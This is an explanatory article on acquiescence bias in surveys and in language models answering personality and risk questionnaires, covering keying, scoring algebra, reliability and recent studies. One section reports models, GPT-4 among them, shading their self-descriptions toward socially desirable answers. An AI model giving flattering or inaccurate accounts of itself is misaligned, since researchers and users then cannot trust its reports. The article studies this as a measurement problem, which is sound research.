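# Acquiescence and agreement bias in language model survey answers

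## What agreement bias is, and how questionnaires are given to language models

Agreement bias, which psychologists usually call acquiescence, is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. For example, a person might agree with both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted" in the same questionnaire. The two answers cancel out and reveal very little about how extraverted the person is. The opposite tendency is called disagreement bias. Psychologists have studied both in people since at least the early 1940s. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and report the scores as the model's personality, values or politics. A model that tends to agree can score as extraverted, anxious or conservative only because of how the items are worded.

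Most of these questionnaires consist of Likert items. A Likert item is a statement followed by graded answers, typically from "strongly disagree" through a neutral midpoint to "strongly agree", which the researcher codes as numbers, such as 1 to 5. A set of items on one topic makes a scale. The researcher averages a respondent's answers over the scale to estimate a trait, the disposition the scale is meant to measure.

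In a questionnaire that measures neuroticism, the tendency to worry and get upset, "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item, meaning that agreeing with it raises the score. "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Agreeing with it lowers the score, so the researcher flips the answer before averaging (a 5 becomes a 1, a 4 becomes a 2). A balanced scale has equal numbers of both kinds. The Big Five Inventory-2, a personality questionnaire, uses balanced scales throughout because, as *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* explains, the amount that a respondent's tendency to agree adds on the forward-keyed items is then subtracted on the reverse-keyed ones.

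The bias rarely cancels completely, because that requires both kinds of item to attract agreement equally. It also requires the bias to work the same way on sentences containing "not", which are common among reverse-keyed items. *Measuring single constructs by single items*, a paper on shortening a personality inventory, calls these assumptions improbable but still recommends balanced scales, partly because they give a rough measure of the bias.

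The psychologist Samuel Messick, in *The Psychology of Acquiescence* (1966), distinguished two tendencies that can produce the same answers. One is a readiness to say "agree" when unsure how to answer. The other is a readiness to accept all sorts of characteristics as descriptions of oneself. Someone who claims to be both extraverted and introverted, as in the opening example, could have either tendency. The item "I am not extraverted" would help to tell them apart, because a person who readily accepts every characteristic has no particular reason to accept a denial of one.

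### What survey researchers found in people

Some of the early work concerned school exams. In 1942 the educational psychologist Lee Cronbach studied how a tendency to answer "true" affects scores on true-false tests. Students who write "true" when they don't know the answer get the true items right by luck and the false items wrong, so the false items separate strong students from weak ones better than the true items do. Cronbach later used the term "response set" for a habit or temporary disposition that makes a person answer differently than they would if the same content came in another form. Messick's encyclopedia entry *Response Sets* lists about a dozen, including guessing and a preference for the extreme ends of a scale. On this account, acquiescence operates mainly when the respondent lacks knowledge or certainty.

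Opinion surveys have the same problem. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser wrote one statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and an opposite statement that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. As many people should agree with the first as disagree with the second. But *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reports that 59.6% agreed with the first and only 43.2% disagreed with the second.

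The survey researcher Jon Krosnick compiled dozens of such results in *Survey Research* (1999). Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with an assertion, while 42% disagreed with its opposite. Across seven, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, and 10% disagreed with both. Answers to mutually exclusive statements ("I enjoy socializing" and "I don't enjoy socializing") should have a correlation near −1, but the average in more than 40 studies was −0.22. When people had to guess what answer an experimenter was imagining, without being given a question, they guessed "agree" much more often than "disagree". Krosnick put the average effect at about 10%, which is the gap between two wordings. If the bias is equally strong in both, it shifts each by only about five points.

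Ten percent is an average, and the size of the bias varies widely. Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected in 2025), tested questions that other scholars had used to count believers in rumours and conspiracy theories. Some respondents saw the original claim, such as that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump, and others saw its negation. The usual wording, in which "true" or "agree" indicates belief in the claim, inflated the estimated number of believers by up to 50%. The bias was also larger among strongly ideological respondents, so it exaggerated the link between ideology and false belief.

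The correction was needed because 14 respondents had an education level of −3105 in the data, a vendor's code that nobody had noticed. With them removed, the most educated respondents appeared to acquiesce the most, contrary to decades of earlier findings. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) repeated the experiment in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* to find out why. On the original online platform, the gap between wordings was 11.7 percentage points, compared with 14.7 in the original data, and the education pattern came back. On a higher-quality panel of about 3,000 people, the gap was 4.9 points and the pattern vanished. They attribute the pattern to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, some of whom presumably lied about having postgraduate degrees. Such respondents probably also account for a good part of the average effect on cheap online panels. The human level of agreement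 bias, and so any comparison with models, depends a lot on which people answered.

### Why people agree, and whether it matters

Researchers have attributed agreement bias to politeness, deference and saving effort. Many psychologists hold that some people are generally agreeable, including when they answer questionnaires, and that it is more polite to agree than to disagree. Sociologists have suggested that respondents who see the interviewer as higher in status may endorse what seems to be the interviewer's opinion. Krosnick favours a third explanation, satisficing, which means settling for a good-enough answer instead of working out the best one. People tend to look first for reasons to believe an assertion. Tired or unmotivated respondents stop before considering the reasons against it, and those who have given up entirely pick "agree" without weighing the statement.

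The evidence Krosnick reviews best supports the satisficing account. Acquiescence is more common when questions are hard and when respondents are tired or have more limited cognitive skills. It is also more common on the telephone than face to face, where people presumably feel more accountable. Tests of the status account have failed about as often as they have succeeded. However, the satisficing account also predicts more acquiescence among people who care little about a topic or hold their opinion weakly, and studies don't find it.

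In 1965 the psychologist Leonard Rorer called the acquiescent response style a myth. He relied on the finding that different measures of acquiescence hardly correlated with one another, although measures of a stable disposition should. Later data partly answered this objection, though the correlations are still low. By Krosnick's averages, a person's tendency to agree on one set of items correlates at 0.34 with the same tendency on a different set of agree-disagree items, and at only 0.16 for yes-no questions. The tendency is fairly stable over one month (0.75) but much less so over four years (0.35). *A New Model for Acquiescence* (Plieninger and Heck, 2018) treats Rorer's claim as rebutted, while noting that some studies still find low consistency. *Heritability of Acquiescence Bias and Item Keying Response Style* also cites recent evidence of stability, in contrast to the older view that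 response biases are temporary and depend on the situation. Rorer seems to have been right that no single strong tendency to agree explains everything, but wrong if he concluded that test users could ignore the problem.

The practical side of the objection lasted longer. In 1982 Kalton and Schuman wrote that the dominant view gave acquiescence little importance in psychological testing, though they had doubts about extending that view to social surveys. *True or False* gives good reason to doubt it for testing too. Its respondents filled in a 162-item questionnaire on social and emotional skills, with three true-keyed and three false-keyed items for each of 18 facets ("true-keyed" here means the same as "forward-keyed"), and the researchers checked how well the scores predicted results on a standardised test of language and mathematics. Scales of false-keyed items predicted those results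 almost twice as well as scales of true-keyed items, much the same asymmetry that Cronbach had seen in exams. Correcting for acquiescence narrowed the gap.

### How a model answers a questionnaire

A language model takes in a text and computes the probability that each token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary comes next. A model's answers all derive from these probabilities, which researchers can convert into a score in several ways. Their choice of method affects what a finding of agreement bias can mean.

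How a researcher gives a questionnaire to a language model depends on the kind of model. A base model is trained only to continue text, so the researcher writes the item as a document with a blank at the end for the model to fill in. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow instructions or match human preferences, so the researcher can ask it to rate the statement.

Researchers can give each item in a fresh conversation or give all the items in one. In a fresh conversation, the model has no access to its earlier answers, so it can endorse "I am extraverted" in one conversation and "I am introverted" in another without the two statements ever appearing in the same text. This contradiction is less strange than it would be in a person who had just read both. In a single conversation, each earlier answer becomes part of the text that the model continues. This can make the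 answers more consistent in content, but it can also make them more consistent in form, because a run of "agree" answers can make another "agree" more likely. A researcher who sees only the final score cannot tell which happened.

Researchers then read the model's answer in one of two ways. The first is to look at the probabilities of the answer tokens. If a model puts 40% on "agree", 35% on "disagree" and the rest on other options, a single query gives the whole distribution and shows that the top two answers were close. The second is to let the model write its answer and record the text. If the software always picks the most likely token, this same model says "agree" every time and looks completely certain. If the software samples in proportion to the probabilities, the split reappears over many repetitions. Generated text is closer to what users see and lets the model reason before answering,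 but researchers have to decide how to handle refusals and long answers. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) used the second method, with independent requests, default sampling and an instruction to reply in one word. Of the yes-no responses, 99.4% contained only a single word.

Finally, the researcher has to decide what counts as a respondent. If one model is one respondent, repeating the questionnaire measures random variation in sampling, not differences between people. The researcher can instead begin each prompt with a description (a retired farmer, a young nurse in Madrid) and treat the model as a population of personas, each with its own row in the data. With many rows, the researcher can compute statistics that survey researchers normally compute for people, such as internal consistency. Internal consistency is how strongly the items of a scale move together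 across respondents, and it is usually summarized by Cronbach's alpha. However, all the rows still come from one model, so a lean toward "agree" in that model can affect every persona.

### Four readings of a single "yes"

Suppose a researcher shows a model a contract clause and asks "Is this clause valid?", with the options "A. Yes" and "B. No", and the model picks "A. Yes". The model may have classified the clause correctly. If it has agreement bias, it will also answer "yes" to "Is this clause void?". Three other biases could produce the same first answer without any tendency to affirm. A model with a position bias tends to pick whichever option comes first, so it switches to "No" when "No" is listed first. A model with a label bias tends to pick the letter "A", so it switches to "No" when the researcher swaps the letters but keeps the order of the answers. A model with an answer-word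 bias tends to pick the word "yes" whatever it means, so it also answers "yes" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", which is the opposite view of the clause.

People have some of these habits too. In Krosnick's review, order effects always favoured the early options in printed lists and nearly always favoured the last options in lists read aloud by an interviewer. Sycophancy is also separate, because it means shifting an answer toward what a particular user has said or seems to want, and a questionnaire item on its own includes no such user.

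The four readings are hard to separate even in a study that sets out to do so. Braun put legal classification questions to five models, first as a neutral choice between two options and then in yes-no forms, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?". For English, Braun concluded that the models lean toward the word "no" regardless of what it means, which would be an answer-word bias. The counts look more like a lean toward rejecting the first option. Under the neutral wording, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times and the second 1,265 times. Consistent answers would give 1,265 noes to the "agree" question and 2,129 to the "disagree" question. The model gave 1,977 and 1,476, so it said "no" too often to "agree" and too rarely to "disagree". The other four models show the same pattern in English. This reading is also uncertain,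 because the neutral question always named that option first, and a position bias could have inflated the baseline.

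## How agreeing with everything changes a questionnaire score

A short equation shows how a trait and a tendency to agree combine in a single answer. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write it as:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the answer and m is the midpoint of the answer scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The trait θ is in the same units as the answers, so θ = 4 is one point above the midpoint. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The directional response bias b is a pull toward one end of the answer scale, whatever the item says. On an agree-disagree scale, a positive b is agreement bias and a negative b is disagreement bias. The noise ε varies from item to item.

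For a forward item the equation reduces to θ + b + ε, and for a reversed item to 2m − θ + b + ε. The trait θ changes sign between the two, but the bias b does not. Psychologists applied this idea to people long before anyone tested language models. For example, *Reversed Item Bias*, by Weijters, Baumgartner and Schillewaert, models inconsistent answers with an extra variable that raises or lowers all of a person's answers equally.

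### From answers to a scale score

Flipping a reversed answer replaces x with 2m − x (6 − x on a five-point scale), which gives θ − b − ε, with the bias subtracted. If p is the share of reversed items, the expected scale score is

(1 − p)(θ + b) + p(θ − b) = θ + (1 − 2p)b

Acquiescence bias has its full effect on the score when a scale has only forward items (p = 0). The effect is half as large when a quarter of the items are reversed (p = 0.25), and it cancels out on average when half are reversed (p = 0.5).

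Suppose a language model answers 4 on a 5-point scale to every item. It scores 4 on a neuroticism scale with only forward items, so it looks anxious. It scores 6 − 4 = 2 on one with only reversed items, so it looks calm. On a balanced scale it scores 3. The neuroticism scale of the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item personality questionnaire, has 33 forward and 27 reversed items and would give 3.1. A researcher could produce almost any score between 2 and 4 by choosing the items, even though the model always answers 4.

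The balanced score of 3 is less wrong than the others, but it isn't evidence of moderate neuroticism, because a model that answers 5 to everything or 1 to everything would also score 3. Balanced keying removes the bias from the average, but it can't recover a trait from answers that never depended on what the items said.

### Estimating the trait and the bias

Call the average answer to the forward items F and the average answer to the reversed items R, before any flipping. The expected values are θ + b for F and 2m − θ + b for R. Subtracting one from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait, which gives two estimates:

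trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

For the model that always answers 4, F and R are both 4, so the trait estimate is 3 and the bias estimate is 1. A respondent with F = 4.5 and R = 2.5 gets a trait estimate of 4 and a bias estimate of 0.5.

The trait estimate equals the ordinary score on a balanced scale. On a lopsided scale, it gives the two kinds of item equal weight, which removes the bias if there are enough reversed items to make R reasonably precise. More elaborate corrections may not improve on this. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* reports no benefit from models with a "random intercept", the statistical term for a quantity like b.

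Some papers report the bias on a different scale. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, define "agree bias" as the average score on forward items minus the average flipped score on reversed items. On a five-point scale, this is F − (6 − R) = F + R − 6 = 2b. The model that always answers 4 has an agree bias of 4 − 2 = 2. They found agree biases of 0.6 to 1.5 in three language models, which correspond to b between 0.3 and 0.75.

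The equation can predict answers beyond the ends of the scale. For a respondent with θ = 5 and b = 1, it predicts 6 on forward items, but the highest available answer is 5. With R = 2, the estimates are then 4.5 for the trait and 0.5 for the bias, both too low. A respondent that always picks 5 has the maximum bias of 2 and necessarily a trait estimate of 3. The equation treats trait and bias as independent across respondents, but they can't be entirely independent on a short answer scale.

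### Why biased answers look reliable

A bias shared across items can produce the high internal consistency that researchers often report to defend a personality score. If some language models lean toward "agree" and others toward "disagree", the first group will score higher on every forward item, and the items will correlate even if the models don't differ in the trait.

Cronbach's alpha is nr/[1 + (n − 1)r], where n is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items after flipping the reverse-keyed ones. Suppose there are ten items, and that across respondents the trait has a variance of 0.1, the bias 0.9 and the noise 1. Each item then has a variance of 2. Two items with the same keying share both trait and bias, so their covariance is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 and their correlation is 0.5. For two items with opposite keying, flipping one reverses the sign of its bias,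 so their covariance is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and their correlation is −0.4.

If all ten items are forward-keyed, the mean correlation between items is 0.5 and alpha is 5/5.5, or about 0.91. If five are reversed, 20 pairs of items have a correlation of 0.5 and 25 have a correlation of −0.4. The correlations add up to zero, so alpha is 0.

| Reversed items out of ten | Score of a model that always answers 4 | Average correlation r | Alpha | Share of score variance due to the trait |
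|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 1 | 3.8 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 13% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 29% |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 50% |

The scale with the highest alpha is the worst measure of the trait because its scores, though highly repeatable, mostly reflect bias. The balanced scale has an alpha of 0 because agreeing raises the score on some items and lowers it on others, yet half the variance in its scores comes from the trait.

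If we swap the two variances, so that the trait has 0.9 and the bias 0.1, the forward-only scale again has an alpha of 0.91, while the balanced scale has 0.89. A high alpha on a forward-only scale therefore doesn't show whether respondents differ mainly in the trait or in how readily they agree.

Careless human respondents have the same effect. Fong, Ho and Lam (2010), in *Evaluation of internal reliability in the presence of inconsistent responses*, calculated that people who give the same answer to every item inflate alpha when all items point the same way and generally lower it when directions are mixed. They applied this to a health questionnaire that about 33,000 adolescents in Hong Kong had filled in. A mental health scale with one positive and one negative item had an alpha of only 0.33, which they estimated could have been as high as 0.66 without the careless answers.

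Alpha also requires that a single common factor explain the answers reasonably well. Sühr and colleagues checked this for three language models and found poor fit for all three, despite alphas as high as 0.94. GPT-4's answers fit about as well as people's on the simplest version of this check, but neither set met the usual thresholds.

### What the forward-reverse correlation reveals

With many respondents, the correlation between F and R shows whether trait or bias accounts for more of the differences between respondents. The correlation is negative if they differ mainly in the trait, because those with a high F tend to have a low R, and positive if they differ mainly in bias, because F and R then rise and fall together.

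Because the trait enters F and R with opposite signs and the bias with the same sign, their covariance is var(b) − var(θ). With enough items for the noise to average out, F and R each have a variance of var(b) + var(θ). The correlation is therefore

ρ = [var(b) − var(θ)] / [var(b) + var(θ)]

and rearranging gives the share of the variance that is due to bias:

var(b) / [var(b) + var(θ)] = (1 + ρ)/2

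A correlation of −1 means no bias variance, 0 means equal amounts of bias and trait variance, and +1 means no trait variance. In a sample of 20,993 people, Meyer and colleagues found a correlation of −0.82 for neuroticism, so bias made up 9% of the variance. For the language models they tested, the correlation was positive on all five traits.

Noise pulls the estimated bias share toward one half, whether the true share is above or below it. In the ten-item example, which has five items of each kind, noise adds 0.2 to the variance of both F and R. This lowers their correlation from 0.8 to 0.67, so the estimated share is 0.83 when the true share is 0.9. With 24 or more items of each kind, as in the personality data of Meyer and colleagues, the effect is negligible.

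The bias share describes differences between respondents, not how much any of them agrees, so showing that models agree too much also requires the average b. If every language model had a b of 1, var(b) and the bias share would both be zero, even though every forward-only score would be a full point too high. If half the models had a b of 1 and half a b of −1, the share could be close to 100% with no overall lean toward agreement. A small bias can also produce a large share if the respondents hardly differ in the trait.

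### When reversed items are not true opposites

"I keep my cool" and "I worry about things" are not exact opposites, although the discussion so far has treated them that way. A person can worry constantly and still stay calm in front of others. If that person honestly agrees with both statements, the formula counts the answers as agreement bias.

If both kinds of item are easy to endorse, the estimate of b rises for everyone, but the correlation ρ stays the same because everyone's answers shift by the same amount. Sühr and colleagues found that the average agree bias was close to zero among about a million people who answered the same 50 items. The items themselves therefore don't cause double agreement, at least in people.

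The error would be worse if the forward and reversed items measured two unrelated traits. Then ρ would be 0, and the formula would give a bias share of 50% with no bias present. A clearly positive correlation is stronger evidence of bias, because without bias it would mean that respondents who worry more also tend to stay calm more.

The equation also applies the same b to every item. If the bias is 1 on forward items and 0.5 on reversed ones, the score on a balanced scale is still off by half the difference, or 0.25. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* gives a reason to expect unequal effects. Answers to a plainly wrong item bunch near the bottom of the scale, so agreement bias affects it differently from a more doubtful item.

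Researchers can estimate a general bias without using opposite statements. Weijters and colleagues averaged each person's agreement with 48 unrelated statements, such as "Fashion is irrelevant". In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten language models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as concreteness and morality. They split each rating into what the models share, an overall offset for each model, that model's particular response to the word, and noise. The particular responses made up 16.9% of the variance on average, and a constant lean toward high numbers can't explain them. But this method can't remove the bias from an ordinary personality score. A model's extraversion is its overall level across the extraversion items, so a genuine trait and a bias would both end up in the offset. A model that uses more extreme ratings than the others could also appear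 to have particular responses to words.

### When the respondent misses the "not"

A reversed item doesn't have to contain a negation. Solís Salazar illustrates the options with "people are not honest", "people are dishonest" and "people are not dishonest". The first two reverse the meaning of "people are honest", and the third restores it. In *Misresponse to survey questions*, Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters treat errors caused by reversal, negation and opposite wording as separate problems.

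Misreading negation can produce the same scores as response bias. If a scale's reversed items are all negated, a language model with θ = 4 and no bias that ignores every "not" will answer 4 to both kinds of item, and the formulas will give it a trait of 3 and a bias of 1. A similar model with θ = 2 will answer 2 throughout and get a bias of −1. In a group made up only of such models, ρ would be +1 and the bias share 100%, even though none of them tends to agree or disagree.

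There are two ways to distinguish misread reversed items from a real pull toward "agree". First, if a model misreads a fraction q of the reversed items, the estimated bias is q(θ − m), so it follows the trait. A model high in conscientiousness and low in neuroticism would seem to have agreement bias on the conscientiousness scale and disagreement bias on the neuroticism scale, whereas a real pull toward "agree" would appear as agreement bias on both. Second, misreading by itself makes the correlation ρ positive only when q exceeds one half.

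Error rates that high are possible on some tasks. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model had answered the original question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated one in 37–71% of cases, and more often when it had been confident. These are odd, open questions, however, so the rates may not carry over to questionnaire items such as "I do not worry about things". There is direct evidence from questionnaires that negation doesn't explain Meyer and colleagues' result, because their forward-reverse correlations changed by between −0.03 and +0.08 when they recomputed them using only reversed items without negation.

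People miss reversals for a different reason. After several similar items, they expect the next one to be similar and stop reading closely. In an experiment with 306 British adults, Weijters and colleagues varied the order of self-esteem items and measured how much inconsistency remained after accounting for general agreement. The variance of that remaining inconsistency was 0.37 when the reversal followed a block of four items worded in the same direction, and 0.10 when unrelated items separated the statements. A language model could show this effect only if it answers the items in a single conversation.

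### Agreement, high numbers and last options

On a typical form, "strongly agree" is also the number 5 and the last option in the list. A positive b might therefore come from a preference for agreeing, for high numbers or for the end of the list. Reversed items can't separate these preferences because all three shift answers to forward and reversed items in the same direction.

To separate them, the researcher has to change the answer scale. Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave language models moral statements with six versions of the instructions. Some used numbers, with 7 meaning "strongly agree" or, in the inverted version, "strongly disagree". Others used only words, in either order. Let w be the pull toward agreeing, h the pull toward high numbers and l the pull toward the last option. If the numbers always run from 1 to 7, the total pulls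 toward "agree" are:

| Answer scale | Usual direction | Inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | w + h + l | w − h − l |
| Words only | w + l | w − l |

Half the difference between the two word-only versions gives l, and half the difference between the two numbered versions gives h + l. Averaging a version with its inversion removes h and l but leaves w. Since all the original statements in this benchmark are forward-keyed, the averaged scores still contain any real tendency to agree. But that tendency can't explain the whole pattern, because most models endorsed helping strangers impartially and rejected harming some people to save others.

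Answer order can have a large effect. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the order moved a small language model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, in favour of later options. On a five-point scale, that is a difference of 0.8 points between the two orders, or a b of about 0.4 from position alone.

Reversing the answer scale for every item changes which answer such a bias favors but doesn't remove the bias, which still pulls forward and reversed items in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale for only half the items, an approach nobody had tested at the time. By the same algebra, that would cancel h and l in the average but not w.

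### Why flattering answers count as trait

Respondents may also choose answers that make them look good. Most people consider it desirable to be agreeable, conscientious, extraverted and open, and undesirable to be neurotic. A language model that answers this way will disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool". If its answers are 2 and 4, the trait estimate is 2 and the bias estimate is 0. A calm respondent with no response bias could get the same estimates, so balancing the scale does not correct for this kind of bias.

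Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine language models 50 invented personas and asked them to answer either honestly or in a way that would make a very good impression. On ordinary rating scales, the instruction to make a good impression moved every trait estimate in the desirable direction for every model. When the models instead had to compare two equally desirable statements, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained statistically significant.

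Models can shift this way without instructions. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 either one personality item per prompt or twenty. With twenty, its extraversion score rose from 3.00 to 3.74 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. They repeated the test with all items forward-keyed and with all items reversed. If the shift were purely a change in b, it would have changed direction on the reversed version, but it kept its direction and shrank from 0.76 points to 0.37. By the equation, the part that survives reversal behaves like trait. The rest could be agreement bias or trouble with negation, since the reversed items used negations.

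The effect of choosing flattering answers counts as part of the trait only if the flattering answer switches between agree and disagree when the keying reverses. "I love lively parties" and "I treasure quiet evenings" have opposite keying for extraversion, but both sound pleasant. A model that agrees with both to make a good impression would get a positive b, which would count as agreement bias in the formulas.

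## Experiments with reversed personality items

In 2023, Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item questionnaire on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken the same test online. Their measure of agree bias, which equals 2b, was 0.6 for GPT-4, 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and roughly zero for people.

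An agree bias of 1.5 is very rare in people (p < 0.005). GPT-4's tendency to agree with opposite items was less unusual, but still stronger than that of 89% of the human sample.

This calculation requires flipping the reversed answers before subtracting. Otherwise, a respondent who agrees with everything gets a bias of zero, and one who answers based on the content gets a large bias. *Probable but Not Valid*, an October 2026 paper on models as survey respondents, corrects an earlier audit that skipped this step. After this and a related scoring correction, the paper puts the acquiescence shift of GPT-5.4 mini at 0.21 standard deviations, down from 1.29 in the audit.

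Sühr and colleagues then added personas by putting a short self-description, such as "I love to hike", before each item of the Big Five Inventory-2. They collected 100 completed questionnaires per model and set-up. In human data, the items fall into five groups, one per trait, and forward and reversed items within a group correlate negatively. None of the three models' answers reproduced the five groups. Only GPT-4's answers separated forward from reversed items, and only partly. Without personas, the models' answers varied too little for this analysis, even when sampling was made more random.

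Salecha and colleagues used reversed items to test whether agreement bias explained why GPT-4 gave more flattering answers when it received many items at once. The average shift was 0.81 points on the ordinary questionnaire, which mixes forward and reversed items, and 0.38 points when every item was reversed.

Trouble with negation, mentioned earlier, explains that drop better than a growing tendency to agree. If growing agreement were the cause, the result for the mixed questionnaire should have been between those for the reversed version and the forward-only version (0.76), at about 0.57 for an even mix. Instead, it roughly matched the forward-only result.

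### Fifty-six models as a sample of respondents

A handful of models is too few to show how models differ from one another. Meyer and colleagues treated each of 56 instruction-tuned models as one respondent, much as a psychologist would treat 56 people. Forty-six were open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, which anyone can download. The ten proprietary models were three versions of Anthropic's Claude, three of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, two Qwen models from Alibaba, one Gemini from Google and one Grok from xAI.

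Every model answered the 300 items of the IPIP-NEO-300, each in a fresh conversation and with the wording that people see. The models also took 24 tests of risk preference, which were either questionnaires or tasks such as choosing between two gambles. A sample of 1,507 people had taken the risk tests in a laboratory. For the gambles, the equivalent of reversing an item is to label the risky option A instead of B, because a respondent who chose B for its risk will then switch to A, while one who prefers the letter B will choose B again.

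Meyer and colleagues first correlated the average answer to forward items with the average answer to reversed items. A positive correlation suggests agreement bias, while a negative one suggests that the answers reflect the trait being measured.

| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
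| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

Converted into shares of variance, bias accounts for 81–90% of the differences between models, compared with 9–16% of the differences between people.

Five of the models gave the same number for all 300 items. Four of them are small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, but the fifth, TildeOpen, has 30 billion. These models inflate the result because their answers are pure bias by definition. Without them, the correlations fall to between +0.55 and +0.74, which still gives bias shares of roughly 78–87% by the same formula. The estimates are imprecise because there are only about 50 respondents. In the reduced sample, the 95% interval for agreeableness runs from +0.32 to +0.72, but none of the intervals comes close to the human values.

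### The bias runs in both directions

Meyer and colleagues found that some models lean toward "agree" and others toward "disagree", so these numbers don't prove that language models in general agree too much. The three models that Sühr and colleagues tested all leaned toward agreement, but a sample of three early chatbots could easily miss models that lean the other way. The larger study supports the conclusion that models differ in how they lean, and that these differences are much larger than any differences in personality they may have.

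The 81–90% is the share of the variance between models that comes from bias, not the share of any one answer. Suppose a group of models all have an agreeableness close to 4 on the five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their biases have a standard deviation of 0.3. Bias then accounts for 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01), or 90%, of the variance. Yet a typical model in this group, with a bias of +0.3, averages 4.3 on forward items and 2.3 on reversed ones. It clearly distinguishes between the two, and a balanced scale would correctly score it at 4.

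The results are worse for the real models than for the invented ones, because the real models' estimates cluster near the midpoint of every trait. An estimate near the midpoint means that a model gives about the same average answer to forward and reversed items. This finding is separate from the bias share, and in some ways it does more to undermine descriptions of a model as agreeable or anxious.

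A model can still score at the midpoint for several reasons. A model that ignores the content does so automatically, as the five constant responders do. So does a model that picks "neither" throughout as its honest answer. Another model might react strongly to individual items in ways that cancel out over the scale. It could reject "I like to go to parties" because it has no body, and accept other extraversion items because it talks to people all day. In the equation, those reactions would count as noise, however stable they were. The word-rating study by Kriegmair and Wulff (Wulff worked on both studies) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Reactions of particular models to particular words accounted for 4.8% to 34.0% of the variance, depending on what the models were rating, and formed recognisable patterns across the ratings.

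The number of items per prompt probably matters as well. When Salecha and colleagues gave GPT-4 one item at a time, as Meyer and colleagues did in their main analysis, its trait scores ranged from 2.87 to 3.64. With twenty items per prompt, they ranged from 2.02 to 4.41. Some of the clustering may therefore come from asking items one at a time. A shift shared by all models would hardly affect the bias share, though, because it would move all their scores together.

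### Reliability that depends on the wording of the test

The share of reversed items in the 29 tests (five personality traits and 24 risk measures) ranges from none to half. Meyer and colleagues found that models look less consistent on tests with more reversed items. Across the tests, the share of reversed items correlates at −0.95 with the average correlation between items.

On tests with few or no reversed items, the items correlated at 0.61 on average across models, and Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. Most psychologists would accept such values as evidence of a good scale. On balanced tests, the average correlation was close to zero. Alpha was negative on some of them, down to −0.52 on one task, which happens when items tend to correlate negatively with each other after reverse-scoring.

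In people, the same correlation across tests was −0.41. People answered less consistently than the models on the one-sided tests and more consistently on the balanced ones. So the models' excellent reliability on one-sided tests is not evidence that they have clearer personalities than people.

The decline has much the same shape as in the previous section's ten-item example. Here again, an alpha of zero doesn't prove that the trait is absent, so the forward-reverse correlations are better evidence of whether it is present.

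In a third analysis, Meyer and colleagues scored each model twice on 14 tests with both kinds of item, once using only the forward items and once using only the reversed items. The two resulting profiles would match if the answers reflected the trait. The bias is half the gap between the profiles. Its average size was 0.09 for the average person, whose profiles nearly matched. For the models it ranged from 0.15 to 0.99, with an average of 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.23 for proprietary ones. A researcher could therefore make many of these models look more or less neurotic, or more or less fond of risk, by choosing which set of items to use.

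The gap was wider for risk (0.51) than for personality (0.30), but one of the risk tasks may overstate position bias. In Decisions from Description, a set of choices between gambles, the position of the risky option depends on whether the gamble involves gains or losses. People often play safe with gains and take chances with losses. A model that did the same would pick the same position every time, and the analysis would count this meaningful pattern as position bias. This affects only one of the 14 tests, so it can't explain the overall result.

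### Negation, answer order, context and size

Dropping the negated items barely changed the personality correlations, as the previous section noted. The Barratt scale, an impulsivity questionnaire in the risk battery, provides a second check. It has reversed items, but only one of its 30 items uses explicit negation, and it also follows the general pattern.

Meyer and colleagues also varied how they asked the questions. They showed each item alone or after the preceding ones, took the model's answer from its written text or from the probabilities of the answer tokens, and listed the answer options in the usual or the opposite order. In another variant, they used the recorded answers of the 1,507 people as the earlier part of the conversation and had the model answer the next item. Across ten such conditions, the correlation between reversed items and consistency stayed between −0.83 and −0.95.

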